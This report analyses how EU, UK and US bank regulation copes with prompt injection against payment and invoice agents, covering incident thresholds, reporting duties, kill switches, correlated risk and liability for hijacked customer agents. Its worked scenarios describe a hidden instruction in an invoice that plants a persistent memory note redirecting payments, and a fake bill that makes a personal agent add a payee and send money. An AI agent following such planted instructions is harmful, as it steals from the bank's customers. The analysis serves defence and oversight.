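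PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* explains that designation brings annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. Suppliers left off the list may apply to join it, so a model developer could volunteer. If a developer doesn't, the authorities might still reach it indirectly in some cases. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that they could look at designated companies' subcontracting procedures.

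In the UK, the Treasury decides which companies to designate as critical third parties. It named the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no limit.

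In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. The Treasury has since acted on the cloud providers. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI.

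The regime's history suggests that a decision on model developers could take years. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk from cloud providers in 2018 and concluded in 2021 that the risk might need more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first designations took effect three years later.

Designating a company as a critical third party in the UK could help small banks with prompt injection, because the company's duty to communicate could get them warnings they lack the power to negotiate for. Designated companies must communicate promptly with regulators and customers, particularly during major incidents, and manage risks to their critical services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must also follow six fundamental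 rules that resemble the principles for regulated financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*.

But the regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that these companies provide to finance. A model that follows a planted instruction is still running, and an attack on one bank wouldn't threaten the financial system. The case for designation depends on many banks sharing a weakness. If someone published an attack that worked on a widely used model, hundreds of banks might have to switch off their agents on the same day. The regime is meant to prevent that kind of disruption, so the regulators would have good reason to ask the developer how it would respond.

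The United States has no equivalent list. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal agencies examine companies that perform services such as bookkeeping and clerical work for a bank. An agent that processes invoices does similar work, so the Act may let agencies examine its vendor. The Act less clearly covers a developer that only rents the vendor a general-purpose model.

### What the new outside audits could add

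US banks may soon have another source of evidence. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

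A bank could use these audits in due diligence if the companies share the results with customers, which they may not. An audit of internal controls could show whether a developer tests each new model for prompt injection before release, whether anyone can overrule a bad result, and how the developer decides whether to tell customers about a weakness. The bank can't easily check these things itself, and knowing them would also help it decide how far to trust the figures in a system card.

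The bank should find out whether the auditor ran attacks or only read the developer's records of them. It should also ask which model version the audit covered, because the developer may have replaced that version by the time the report appears. A developer with lax procedures could pass an audit that only checks whether it follows them.

Even a thorough audit would cover only the developer's product, not the vendor's system prompt, the tools the bank connected or the permission to edit supplier records. A bank that rents its model from a company outside the six, such as Amazon or Mistral, wouldn't get even that audit under the agreement.

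## Would operational resilience rules notice a redirected agent?

EU rules would probably require a bank to report a slow theft by a redirected payment agent, but only after the bank had discovered it. Under the new UK and current US rules, the bank might never have to report the theft as an operational incident. These rules are mainly about services that stop, and a redirected agent can steal while the service runs normally.

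### How the rules work

Under operational resilience rules, a bank identifies the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as payments, and decides how much disruption to each would be tolerable. It then works out which staff, systems and suppliers each service depends on, and tests whether the service could stay within its limit in a severe but plausible scenario. When a serious incident happens, the bank reports it, restores the service and fixes the cause.

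UK regulators use the term "impact tolerance" for the most disruption an important service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable or threatens the bank or the financial system. Every impact tolerance must include a length of time, and the bank can add other measures, such as the value of the payments affected. For example, a bank might decide that its customers could manage without payments for one day. Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required UK banks to be able to stay within their tolerances.

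In principles published in 2021, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, asked banks to set a similar "tolerance for disruption". This tolerance covers every type of operational risk, including fraud, but the principles contain no threshold for reporting an incident. The EU's DORA contains reporting duties and binding rules on testing, recovery and suppliers. The United States has guidance on resilience for its largest banks and a separate rule on reporting computer-security incidents.

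### Three weeks of small thefts

The invoice agent pays the bank's own suppliers, but regulators care more about customers' payments. So suppose an EU bank offers a payment agent to 20,000 small businesses. The businesses upload their suppliers' invoices, and the agent prepares 8,000 payments a day, worth €12 million in total.

A criminal hides an instruction in one invoice. The instruction makes the agent save a note in the memory it uses for all customers. Every working day after that, the note causes the agent to put the criminal's account numbers on 20 payments averaging €400. The criminal has opened these accounts in names similar enough to the suppliers' names to pass the bank's payee check.

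After 15 working days, 300 customers have each lost one payment, and the criminal has €120,000. No system has stopped or slowed down. Complaints began in the second week, but the bank treated each one as a separate dispute. On the Monday after the third week, an employee realises the complaints have a common cause.

The table applies the thresholds in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772*, which defines when an incident is "major" under DORA.

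| Ground | What happened | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 300 of 20,000 (1.5%) | Over 10%, or over 100,000 | No |
| Transactions | 300 payments (3.75% of a day's number), €120,000 (1% of a day's value) | Over 10% of the daily average number or value | No |
| Downtime | None | Over 2 hours, for systems behind critical functions | No |
| Duration | Three weeks | Over 24 hours | Yes, on the second day |
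| Money | €120,000 | Over €100,000 in costs and losses | Yes, on the 13th working day |
| Reputation | Complaints from several customers | Repetitive complaints from different clients, or media coverage | Probably, in the second week |
| Data | Altered account numbers | Harm to business objectives or compliance, or malicious unauthorised access | Arguable |

An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets two of these thresholds. Payment services count as critical because a company needs authorisation to provide them. The theft meets the duration and money thresholds, so the bank must report it.

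Duration and downtime are alternative tests, so an incident that lasts for weeks can qualify without any outage. The financial test includes the cost of overtime, lawyers and forensic specialists, and money the bank later recovers is not deducted. If the criminal had stolen only €60,000, the total would still exceed the €100,000 threshold once the investigation cost more than €40,000.

Logging 300 disputes separately would not by itself exempt a bank from reporting them. Most institutions must check every month for recurring incidents and combine those that happened at least twice in six months and have the same apparent root cause. The bank can only combine the disputes this way if someone recognises their shared cause.

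The bank must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). It must send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within another month. In this example, the supervisor would hear about the theft by Tuesday, more than three weeks after it began.

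### Does a planted instruction count as access?

Malicious and unauthorised access to a bank's systems can be enough on its own to make an incident major if the access may result in data losses, which include altered data. The European Commission explained that an intrusion might not meet most of the other criteria, and that it can have serious consequences even if its effects aren't immediately known.

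The bank could argue that a planted invoice involves no unauthorised access, just as a supplier could under a typical contract. A supervisor could reply that the criminal controlled what the agent did inside the payment system, which has the same effect as logging in. In the text of DORA on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the definition of a cyber-attack includes attempts to "make unauthorised use of" an asset as well as attempts to gain access to it. That definition clearly covers the theft, but it also suggests that the drafters distinguished use from access, and the threshold mentions only access. Neither text defines "access".

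Whether a planted instruction counts as access matters most for the original invoice agent, whose work needs no authorisation and probably isn't a critical function. If it does count, the bank might have to report a single altered supplier record. If it doesn't, the bank could lose €120,000 through the agent and have no duty under DORA to report it. The European authorities could settle this with a short clarification.

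### The same theft in the UK and the United States

New UK rules on reporting incidents start on 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026). Until then, payment providers have a separate regime. The new rules define an operational incident as a disruption to a firm's operations that interrupts a service to an outside user or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that user's data.

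The altered account numbers affect the integrity of customers' data. The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) weakens the argument a bank might make that nothing disrupted its operations. The paper's examples include an employee who uploads a faulty file, after which the firm misallocates funds across many users.

The thresholds are harder to meet. The bank must reasonably believe that the incident risks causing intolerable harm from which consumers can't easily recover, or that it threatens the soundness of firms or the stability of markets. A business that loses about €400 and gets a refund hasn't suffered intolerable harm. In the FCA's example of a reportable cyber incident at a payment firm, more than 5,000 users lose access to their accounts for over two hours. The FCA doesn't treat such figures as fixed limits, but an incident that affects 300 customers and causes no outage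 is far below them.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026) adds a less predictable test. If a bank has formally escalated an incident to senior management or the board, the regulator thinks the bank should probably report it. One bank might tell its board that an outsider had taken control of its agent, while another with the same losses might miss the takeover and record 300 cases of ordinary payment fraud. The first bank would be more likely to have to report.

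An attack that the bank stops in time is a "near miss" and falls outside the new rules. The bank should still consider its general duty to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know. That duty seems likely to cover a planted instruction that worked on a payment agent, even if nobody lost money.

A 2021 rule requires US banks to notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious enough computer-security incident, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The rule's definition of an incident includes actual harm to the integrity of information, so the theft qualifies. But the bank has to notify the regulator only if the incident materially disrupts or degrades its services to a material share of its customers, a business line whose failure would cause a material loss, or operations that matter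 to national financial stability. The theft meets none of these conditions.

The agent's vendor would probably have no duty to warn the bank either, because it must do so only if it has had, or is likely to have, a material disruption of four hours or more. The bank would have to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities about the stolen money, but the report might not mention the planted instruction if the bank hadn't found it yet.

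### Why a running service can escape notice

If the bank's impact tolerance is one day without payments, the theft does not count toward it. An alarm that measures speed and availability would not go off at any point in the three weeks. Galletti (2026) makes a similar point in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* about agents that take unexpected actions in pursuit of a legitimate goal. The resulting weaknesses can be hard to spot at the time and can compound if the agent keeps working.

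EU financial institutions reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities found that most qualified as major because of their duration and downtime, or because of the number of customers and transactions affected. The monthly peaks included an outage of the euro area's main payment system and the power cut in Spain and Portugal, both of which were easy to notice. Only 10% of the incidents concerned cybersecurity, according to A-Team Insight.

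The European authorities suggest that the low number of cyber incidents reflects generally effective safeguards and detection. That may be right, but the count would also exclude any theft that a bank had mistaken for ordinary disputes.

The rules do cover more than interruptions. The EU, UK and US definitions all include loss of integrity. The FCA's handbook lists the manipulation of critical data among the scenarios that firms should consider in their tests. DORA required the European authorities to write testing standards that take account of a function whose quality "deteriorates to an unacceptable level", as well as one that fails completely. A bank could already test for a redirected agent without a new rule.

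The reply is right about what the rules allow, but the rules leave much of the choice to the bank. UK rules require a time limit for every important service, but a limit on wrong payments is optional. A bank could set a limit of ten payments to the wrong accounts before someone notices. The agent in the example would break that limit on its first day. The bank could test the limit by planting a similar note in a copy of the agent and timing how long its staff took to notice.

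DORA also requires banks to detect unusual activity and to set thresholds for alerts. Whether these alerts catch the theft depends on what the bank counts. Twenty wrong payments are 0.25% of the day's payments. But if 40 payments a day normally go to recently changed accounts, another 20 would raise that number by half.

### Attacking the live system

DORA requires selected institutions to undergo a tougher kind of test called threat-led penetration testing, in which specialists imitate real criminals and attack the institution's live systems under controlled conditions. The tests must take place at least every three years and cover several or all of the institution's critical or important functions, according to Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), which reproduces the relevant article.

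The test's scope depends on what a system is for, not on its technology. An agent that prepares customers' payments would be in scope whenever the test covered payments. The invoice agent probably wouldn't be, unless the testers used it to reach something more important.

DORA's definition of these tests doesn't mention language model agents, and it isn't clear whether any EU supervisor has said publicly that agents are in scope. Canada's OSFI has come close to saying so by including optional prompt injection tests in its July bulletin. The ECB has shown that it will set deadlines on AI security, though that doesn't settle what a penetration test must include. In July, it told banks, including the European units of four large US banks, to fix gaps in their defences by 31 October (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*).

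Even if the agent is in scope, the testers may never attack it. They look for the easiest way to reach their target, which might be a stolen password. A bank that wants to know whether outsiders can redirect its agent should make that one of the test's explicit goals.

A live test can reveal things that a test on a copy can't, such as whether an employee approves the altered payment or a colleague questions it. The testers would need to direct the payment to an account the bank controls, in case nobody stops it. The main weakness is the three-year interval between tests, because the developer may replace the language model several times in that period. DORA also requires yearly testing of systems that support critical functions, and attacks on the agent would fit better in those tests.

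### Switching the agent off and recovering

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). For a single bank's agent, the switch can be simple. Staff cancel the agent's login and hold any payments it has prepared but the bank hasn't sent. They shouldn't rely on telling the agent to stop, because it may still be following the criminal's note. They also have to delete that note before restarting the agent, or the thefts will resume.

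Switching off the agent stops both the theft and the service. The outage could meet DORA's downtime threshold after two hours, and at a UK bank it would count towards the impact tolerance. The shutdown would therefore trigger the rules more easily than the theft would. A manager reluctant to cause an outage might wait for more evidence while the agent keeps paying the criminal. Banks can reduce the temptation to wait by deciding in advance who may switch off an agent and on what evidence.

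They also need another way to do the work. If a clerk takes three minutes to prepare a payment, 8,000 payments a day would take 400 hours, or about 53 clerks working seven and a half hours each. A bank that introduced the agent to save on clerks is unlikely to have that many available. It could instead ask customers to enter their own payments through online banking and keep its clerks for wages and urgent bills.

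Reversing the agent's actions is harder. DORA requires banks to keep backups, which can restore an altered record. But every backup from the previous three weeks may contain the criminal's note, so the bank has to find a version from before the attack. The bank must also check that its data is consistent after an incident, but this check would miss the wrong payments. Those payments really took place, so the accounts would match the payment records. To find them, staff would have to compare the account numbers with the original invoices.

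The bank cannot recover the money by restoring a backup. An instant payment in the EU reaches the recipient within ten seconds, and after three weeks the criminal has probably moved most of the money elsewhere. A one-day delay on payments to recently changed accounts would give the bank a chance to cancel them, but it would annoy customers who had changed an account for good reason.

The final report under DORA must include an analysis of the root cause, and the bank needs the text the agent read to write it. The planted invoice arrived three weeks before anyone suspected an attack. If the bank keeps logged documents for only 14 days, the invoice is gone, and the bank can't be sure it has found every altered payment. The bank needs to keep the documents, the agent's saved notes, the model version and a list of the tools the agent used. Rerunning the agent on the same invoice may not reproduce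 the theft, since a language model can respond differently each time.

Anand and colleagues reported in October that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the supervisors feared that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. A senior executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage within six months. Better plans for large outages would help a bank work without its agent, but they wouldn't help it decide when to switch the agent off.

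### When one technique works at many banks

The theft becomes more dangerous if other banks' agents use the same language model. Suppose that 100 banks each have a 1% chance of being robbed this way in a given month. If the attacks are unrelated, an average of one bank is robbed each month, and 20 thefts in the same month would be practically impossible. If all 100 agents share one weakness, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance each month that criminals rob every bank at once.

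Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this mathematically. When agents share a language model, adding more agents never removes all of the risk, because they can all fail together. A deliberate attacker makes this worse, because if one technique works everywhere, the possible reward grows with the number of banks while finding the technique takes no more effort. Each bank also spends too little on prevention, because some of the benefit goes to other banks. The paper explains how the danger arises, but its numbers are only illustrative and don't measure how large the danger is today.

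In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Popowicz reported that by September 2026 the committee thought AI was increasing the risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined.

The same week, ECB president Christine Lagarde warned that firms relying on similar models could react in the same way, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI. Lagarde said most uses still involve limited autonomy, but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion. In November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised a similar concern about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes'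 *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The article also reported that ECB vice president Boris Vujčić had pointed to concentrated technology providers and cyber threats.

Much of this concern is about models that react similarly to the same news. If many traders' models sell at once, prices fall and everyone sees it within minutes. A planted instruction that works at 100 banks, however, could stay hidden because each bank sees only its own small loss. If criminals carried out the example attack at 100 US banks, they would take the equivalent of €12 million, but the 36-hour rule would not require any of the banks to notify its regulator.

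EU banks would have to report, but DORA's thresholds also apply to each institution separately. Supervisors would have to recognise the pattern across 100 reports, some describing the theft as fraud and others, perhaps, as a software fault. The European authorities acknowledge that reporting practices still differ between sectors and countries. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would give companies a single channel for reports, which might make patterns easier to find. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, companies would still have to classify incidents under each law's own criteria, so the single channel wouldn't extend DORA reporting to incidents below its thresholds.

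A bank that finds a planted instruction before it does damage could give other banks the most useful warning. Under DORA, the bank may voluntarily report a "significant cyber threat" if the threat is likely to materialise, could affect other institutions and could do serious enough harm. Supervisors would gain more if banks had to report any planted instruction that worked on a payment agent, whatever the loss. This would create extra work, but a short description of the technique would be enough for other banks to test their own agents.

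Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting banks' shared dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. This would make the worst case less likely, but it could increase the number of successful attacks if some banks had to switch to a weaker model. Suppose that 50 of the 100 banks move to a model with a 10% monthly chance of a shared failure. If the two models fail independently, the chance that criminals rob all 100 banks at once falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the average number of banks robbed each month rises from 1 to 5.5. Some attack techniques work on several families of models, so the banks might get less protection than this calculation suggests.

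Banks can get some of the same protection without changing models, by delaying payments to changed accounts or phoning the supplier first.

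## Who is responsible when the manipulated agent belongs to the customer?

US law does not clearly settle who bears the loss when a criminal redirects a bank customer's agent. Several large banks have changed their terms to put the loss on the customer, but for personal accounts those terms can't override federal consumer law. No US bank supervisor clearly oversees the company that makes the agent.

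### Agents in customers' accounts

On 22 October 2026, Mills reported for Axios that major US banks had detected outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent their username and password, which is against most banks' rules. Some banks had noticed agents phoning their call centres or apparently taking actions the user had not asked for.

Mills did not name the agents involved. In *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, Barmann (2026) gave Meta's Muse as an example of the personal agents that worry banks. Beliūnas (2026) wrote in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that the restrictions began about a week before the Axios report.

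*Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) listed five banks that had restricted or blocked these agents. Banks then began changing their terms. By 21 November, Citi was one of six large banks that had rewritten them or were about to, according to a Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

| Bank | Outside agents in October | Terms on liability by late November |
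|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | Restricted | Changed |
| Bank of America | Restricted | Changed |
| Citi | Restricted | The customer answers for whatever the agent does, even if someone hacks it |
| Wells Fargo | Restricted or blocked | From 24 November, the agent's requests may count as the customer's own |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked | Not mentioned |
| PNC and Citizens | Not mentioned | Changed |

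A Chase spokesperson told Axios that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, so its block seems to have been a precaution.

Mills reported no confirmed loss, and it is unclear how well the blocks have worked. A bank can block only the agents it recognises, and one executive told Mills that their bank struggled to tell agents apart or to know whether a user had authorised them. If an agent runs in the customer's browser and types the right password, the login looks much like any other. Wells Fargo's new terms also suggest it expects some agents to keep getting in.

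### Why the earlier rules miss these agents

Suppose a customer gives a personal agent their bank password and asks it to pay their monthly bills. A criminal emails the customer a fake electricity bill with a hidden instruction to add a new payee and send $3,000. The agent reads the email, logs in, adds the payee and sends the money.

The bank doesn't use the customer's agent to make the bank's own decisions, so the agent isn't one of the bank's models, even under a broad definition such as Canada's. Validators couldn't usefully test it either, because the customer can change its instructions and tools at any time. Outsourcing rules don't help because the bank has no contract with the agent's maker, and the bank's payment service never stops running.

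But the bank still controls its own payment system. It can hold the first payment to a new payee, limit the amount or ask the customer to confirm the payment on another device. These measures work regardless of what the agent has read. US agencies had already asked banks, in 2021 guidance on authentication, to consider the risks from companies that access accounts with customers' permission. The OCC's November framework for examiners mentions external agents.

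### A shared password under Regulation E

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else starts it without actual authority and the customer doesn't benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit is $500, and a customer who doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

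The customer loses this protection if they gave the other person an "access device", such as a card or password. Transfers by that person then count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. Under the official commentary, for example, the customer bears the full loss when a relative or colleague exceeds the authority the customer gave them. But the transfer is unauthorised if the person obtained the password by fraud or robbery.

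Regulation E's definition of a "person" covers human beings and organisations but not software. Who bears the $3,000 loss therefore depends on which person started the transfer. If the customer started it through a tool, or the agent's maker started it with the password it had received, the customer bears the loss. If the criminal started it, the bank has to refund the customer.

A bank would argue that the customer gave the agent access to the account and accepted the risk of what it did there. The customer could reply that they never gave the criminal their password or permission. They could add that a transfer would be unauthorised if malicious software had taken over their browser, and that a hidden instruction does much the same to an agent. The customer's argument seems better, because the criminal chose the payee and the amount, but a court could still decide that the exception covers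 everything the agent did with the password.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent misread a real bill and paid too much | The customer |
| A planted instruction made the agent pay a criminal | Unsettled |
| A criminal stole the password from the agent's maker and logged in | The bank, above the customer's limit |
| The agent made another payment after the customer had told the bank it was no longer authorised | The bank |

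Notifying the bank therefore matters a great deal. If the $3,000 leaves on Monday, the customer tells the bank on Wednesday that the agent is no longer authorized, and the agent sends another $2,000 on Thursday, the bank should bear the second loss. Telling only the agent to stop would not give the customer this protection. Changing the password is also sensible, but it might not cancel a payment the agent has already scheduled.

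### What banks can put in their terms

The earlier version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, already made customers responsible for their representatives' transactions, including "those you did not want or intend". But it defined a representative as a person with authority to act on the account, which is hard to apply to software.

The November version fills that gap. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and may block some tools. The new section is stricter than this summary. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes it as deeming an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

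The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) described the banks' new terms as making customers fully liable for wrong transfers by AI assistants. The banks want this, but the statute behind Regulation E doesn't let customers sign away their rights under it. The statute also makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and the official commentary bars banks from increasing customers' liability for carelessness. Citi's term on hacked agents looks especially weak if a criminal steals the password from the agent's maker and logs in directly.

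The terms could still discourage customers from claiming refunds they are owed. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair. Lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

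Evidence will be a problem in those disputes because a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The agent's maker would have the customer's request and the planted email, if it kept records of them. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) warned that uneven treatment of payment disputes could leave consumers to absorb losses.

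Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts. Under the state laws that govern many business payments, the customer can bear the loss if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. A company that lets its own agent use its bank account therefore has more reason to test the agent. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association of technology auditors, told Daly that auditors should test the agent's whole sequence of actions, not just check each approval separately.

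### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK regulations based on it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer consented.

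The customer in the example consented to pay an electricity bill, not a criminal, but could still lose the refund. A customer who breaks the duty to protect their password, intentionally or through gross negligence, can bear all losses incurred before they notify the bank. Deliberately giving a password to an unlicensed agent might meet that test.

The usual authentication rules offer more practical protection. For most online payments, the bank must check two separate factors, such as a password and a phone, and show the customer the amount and the payee. An agent with only the password could prepare the $3,000 payment, but the customer would have to approve it. This protection fails if the agent also controls the phone, or if the customer approves the payment without reading the details.

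If the customer approves the payment, it may count as authorised. For authorised payments, the UK requires banks to reimburse many fraud victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This scheme is less certain to cover a payment if the criminal deceived only the agent.

A company can also be licensed to start payments from customers' accounts. It then identifies itself to the bank and uses a dedicated connection. If something goes wrong, the bank refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the company made the mistake. The bank can then recover the money from the company if the company was at fault.

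### The argument over blocking

The best reason to block agents is that a password gives them too much power. A customer may want an agent only to check a balance, but the password usually also lets it add payees and send money. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reported a panel's warning that banks had built their fraud and identity defences for humans, not for agents that use a customer's own credentials. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards, told Daly that it was right to limit or end agents' access until they had verifiable credentials.

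Customers still have good reasons to want agents. An agent could find $10,000 in a customer's account that pays almost nothing and move it to one that pays 4%, which would earn the customer about $400 a year. FinRegLab thinks agents could particularly help consumers and small businesses that struggle to get financial services.

The bank would lose a cheap deposit in that example, so its security decision also protects its profits. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* quoted Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consulting firm Capco, on the risk that customers will open their AI agent instead of their bank's app. Meanwhile, fintech companies such as Robinhood and Coinbase are giving agents access.

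Banks have worried before about losing customers to a new channel. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* recalls predictions in the 1990s that internet-only banks would dominate deposits within a decade. The established banks went online themselves, and none of the newcomers the article discusses survived independently. Banks may be trying something similar now. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that they are building their own assistants while tightening the terms for outside ones.

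Beliūnas reported that some of the banks that blocked agents are helping to design official access for Meta's agents. That would be safer than sharing passwords but could leave smaller AI companies without access. OvationCXM, a software vendor, describes a draft US bill that would require online platforms with at least 50 million users to open their interfaces to third-party agents. It warns that large technology platforms could then come between banks and their customers.

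Banks have a strong case for refusing shared passwords, a much weaker one for refusing every other kind of access, and an even weaker one for making customers cover the loss when a criminal redirects their agent. Most customers can't tell whether their agent would follow a hidden instruction, while the bank can delay a payment to a new payee. A bank has less reason to add that delay if it never bears the loss.

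### A right to data, but not to payments

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, gives consumers a right to their financial data in electronic form. The law defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for someone. Congress was thinking of human and corporate agents, and banks and data companies have since argued over who qualifies as a representative.

In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to put this right into practice. It would have required banks to share data for free with companies that customers chose, without relying on customers' passwords. Banks sued, and the bureau decided to reconsider the rule. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it. Unless the bureau has since finished, banks have no enforceable duty under the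 rule to share data with a customer's agent.

Even the 2024 rule would not have given an agent the right to make payments through a bank's website. It covered information such as balances, transactions and account numbers. Mills says most banks have authorised similar read-only access or are moving towards it. Banks already give similar access to budgeting apps such as Quicken.

Read-only access would have prevented the $3,000 payment. But if the agent can also send email, a planted instruction could still make it send the customer's bank statements to a stranger. The bank has no control over the agent's email access.

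### How an agent could identify itself

Banks and technology companies can already give software limited access to a customer's data without giving it the customer's password. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what to share, and the bank gives the company a digital token that works only for that data. The bank can cancel the token without changing the customer's password. Akoya (2026), which sells this kind of data access, argues that agents should be registered in the same way, and that their operators should remain accountable for what happens to the data.

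A customer's agent still has no generally accepted way to show a bank who it works for and what it may do. The FIDO Alliance is working with other standards bodies on digital versions of credentials such as passports and driving licences. Shikiar told Daly that an agent could then point to a verified person who had authorised it to do particular things within set limits. Visa and Google have each published methods, but these are mainly for agents buying from merchants.

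Digital identity documents are also unevenly available. Sweden and Norway have digital bank IDs, and EU countries are due to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, though the European Commission doubts that all of them will meet the deadline. Some US states offer digital driving licences, but Shikiar said most people don't know what to do with them.

Identification alone wouldn't stop prompt injection, because a registered agent can read the same false bill. The limits would help more. If the customer had authorised payments only to their real electricity company, up to $200 a month, the bank would reject a $3,000 payment to a new payee. But if they had told the agent to pay any bill up to $5,000, the criminal would still get the money, and the bank would have good evidence that the customer had allowed the payment.

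### Who supervises the agent's maker?

In the United States, often nobody supervises the maker of a customer's personal agent the way examiners supervise a bank. The Bank Service Company Act covers companies that work for banks, but the agent's maker works for the customer. State money transmitter licences generally apply to companies that receive or send customers' funds, and an agent that only fills in the bank's payment form may do neither.

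The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. They usually investigate after something has gone wrong and don't examine companies regularly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has some authority over companies that provide financial services to consumers, and can choose to supervise those it considers risky. In 2024, it issued a rule to supervise the largest payment apps, but Congress cancelled the rule the following year.

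The UK and the EU have a clearer answer for companies that offer to start payments from customers' accounts. Those companies generally need a licence, and the FCA or a national EU authority supervises them. But if a customer runs an agent on their own computer with a downloaded model, there may be no company providing a payment service, and the bank may be the only supervised firm involved.

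## What are examiners told to look for, and would it limit the damage?

The OCC tells its examiners to look for controls that would limit the damage from a manipulated agent, but it doesn't require banks to adopt them. Narrow permissions would limit the damage most reliably, as long as software outside the model enforces them. Human approval is less reliable because the approver often sees only what the agent has prepared.

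### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments and customer service. The name follows a September executive order, and the OCC now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. In a footnote, the OCC described the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 still covers the other kinds. The framework therefore starts to fill the gap SR 26-2 left, though only for banks the OCC supervises.

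It has sixteen components, each an area of control, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
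| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

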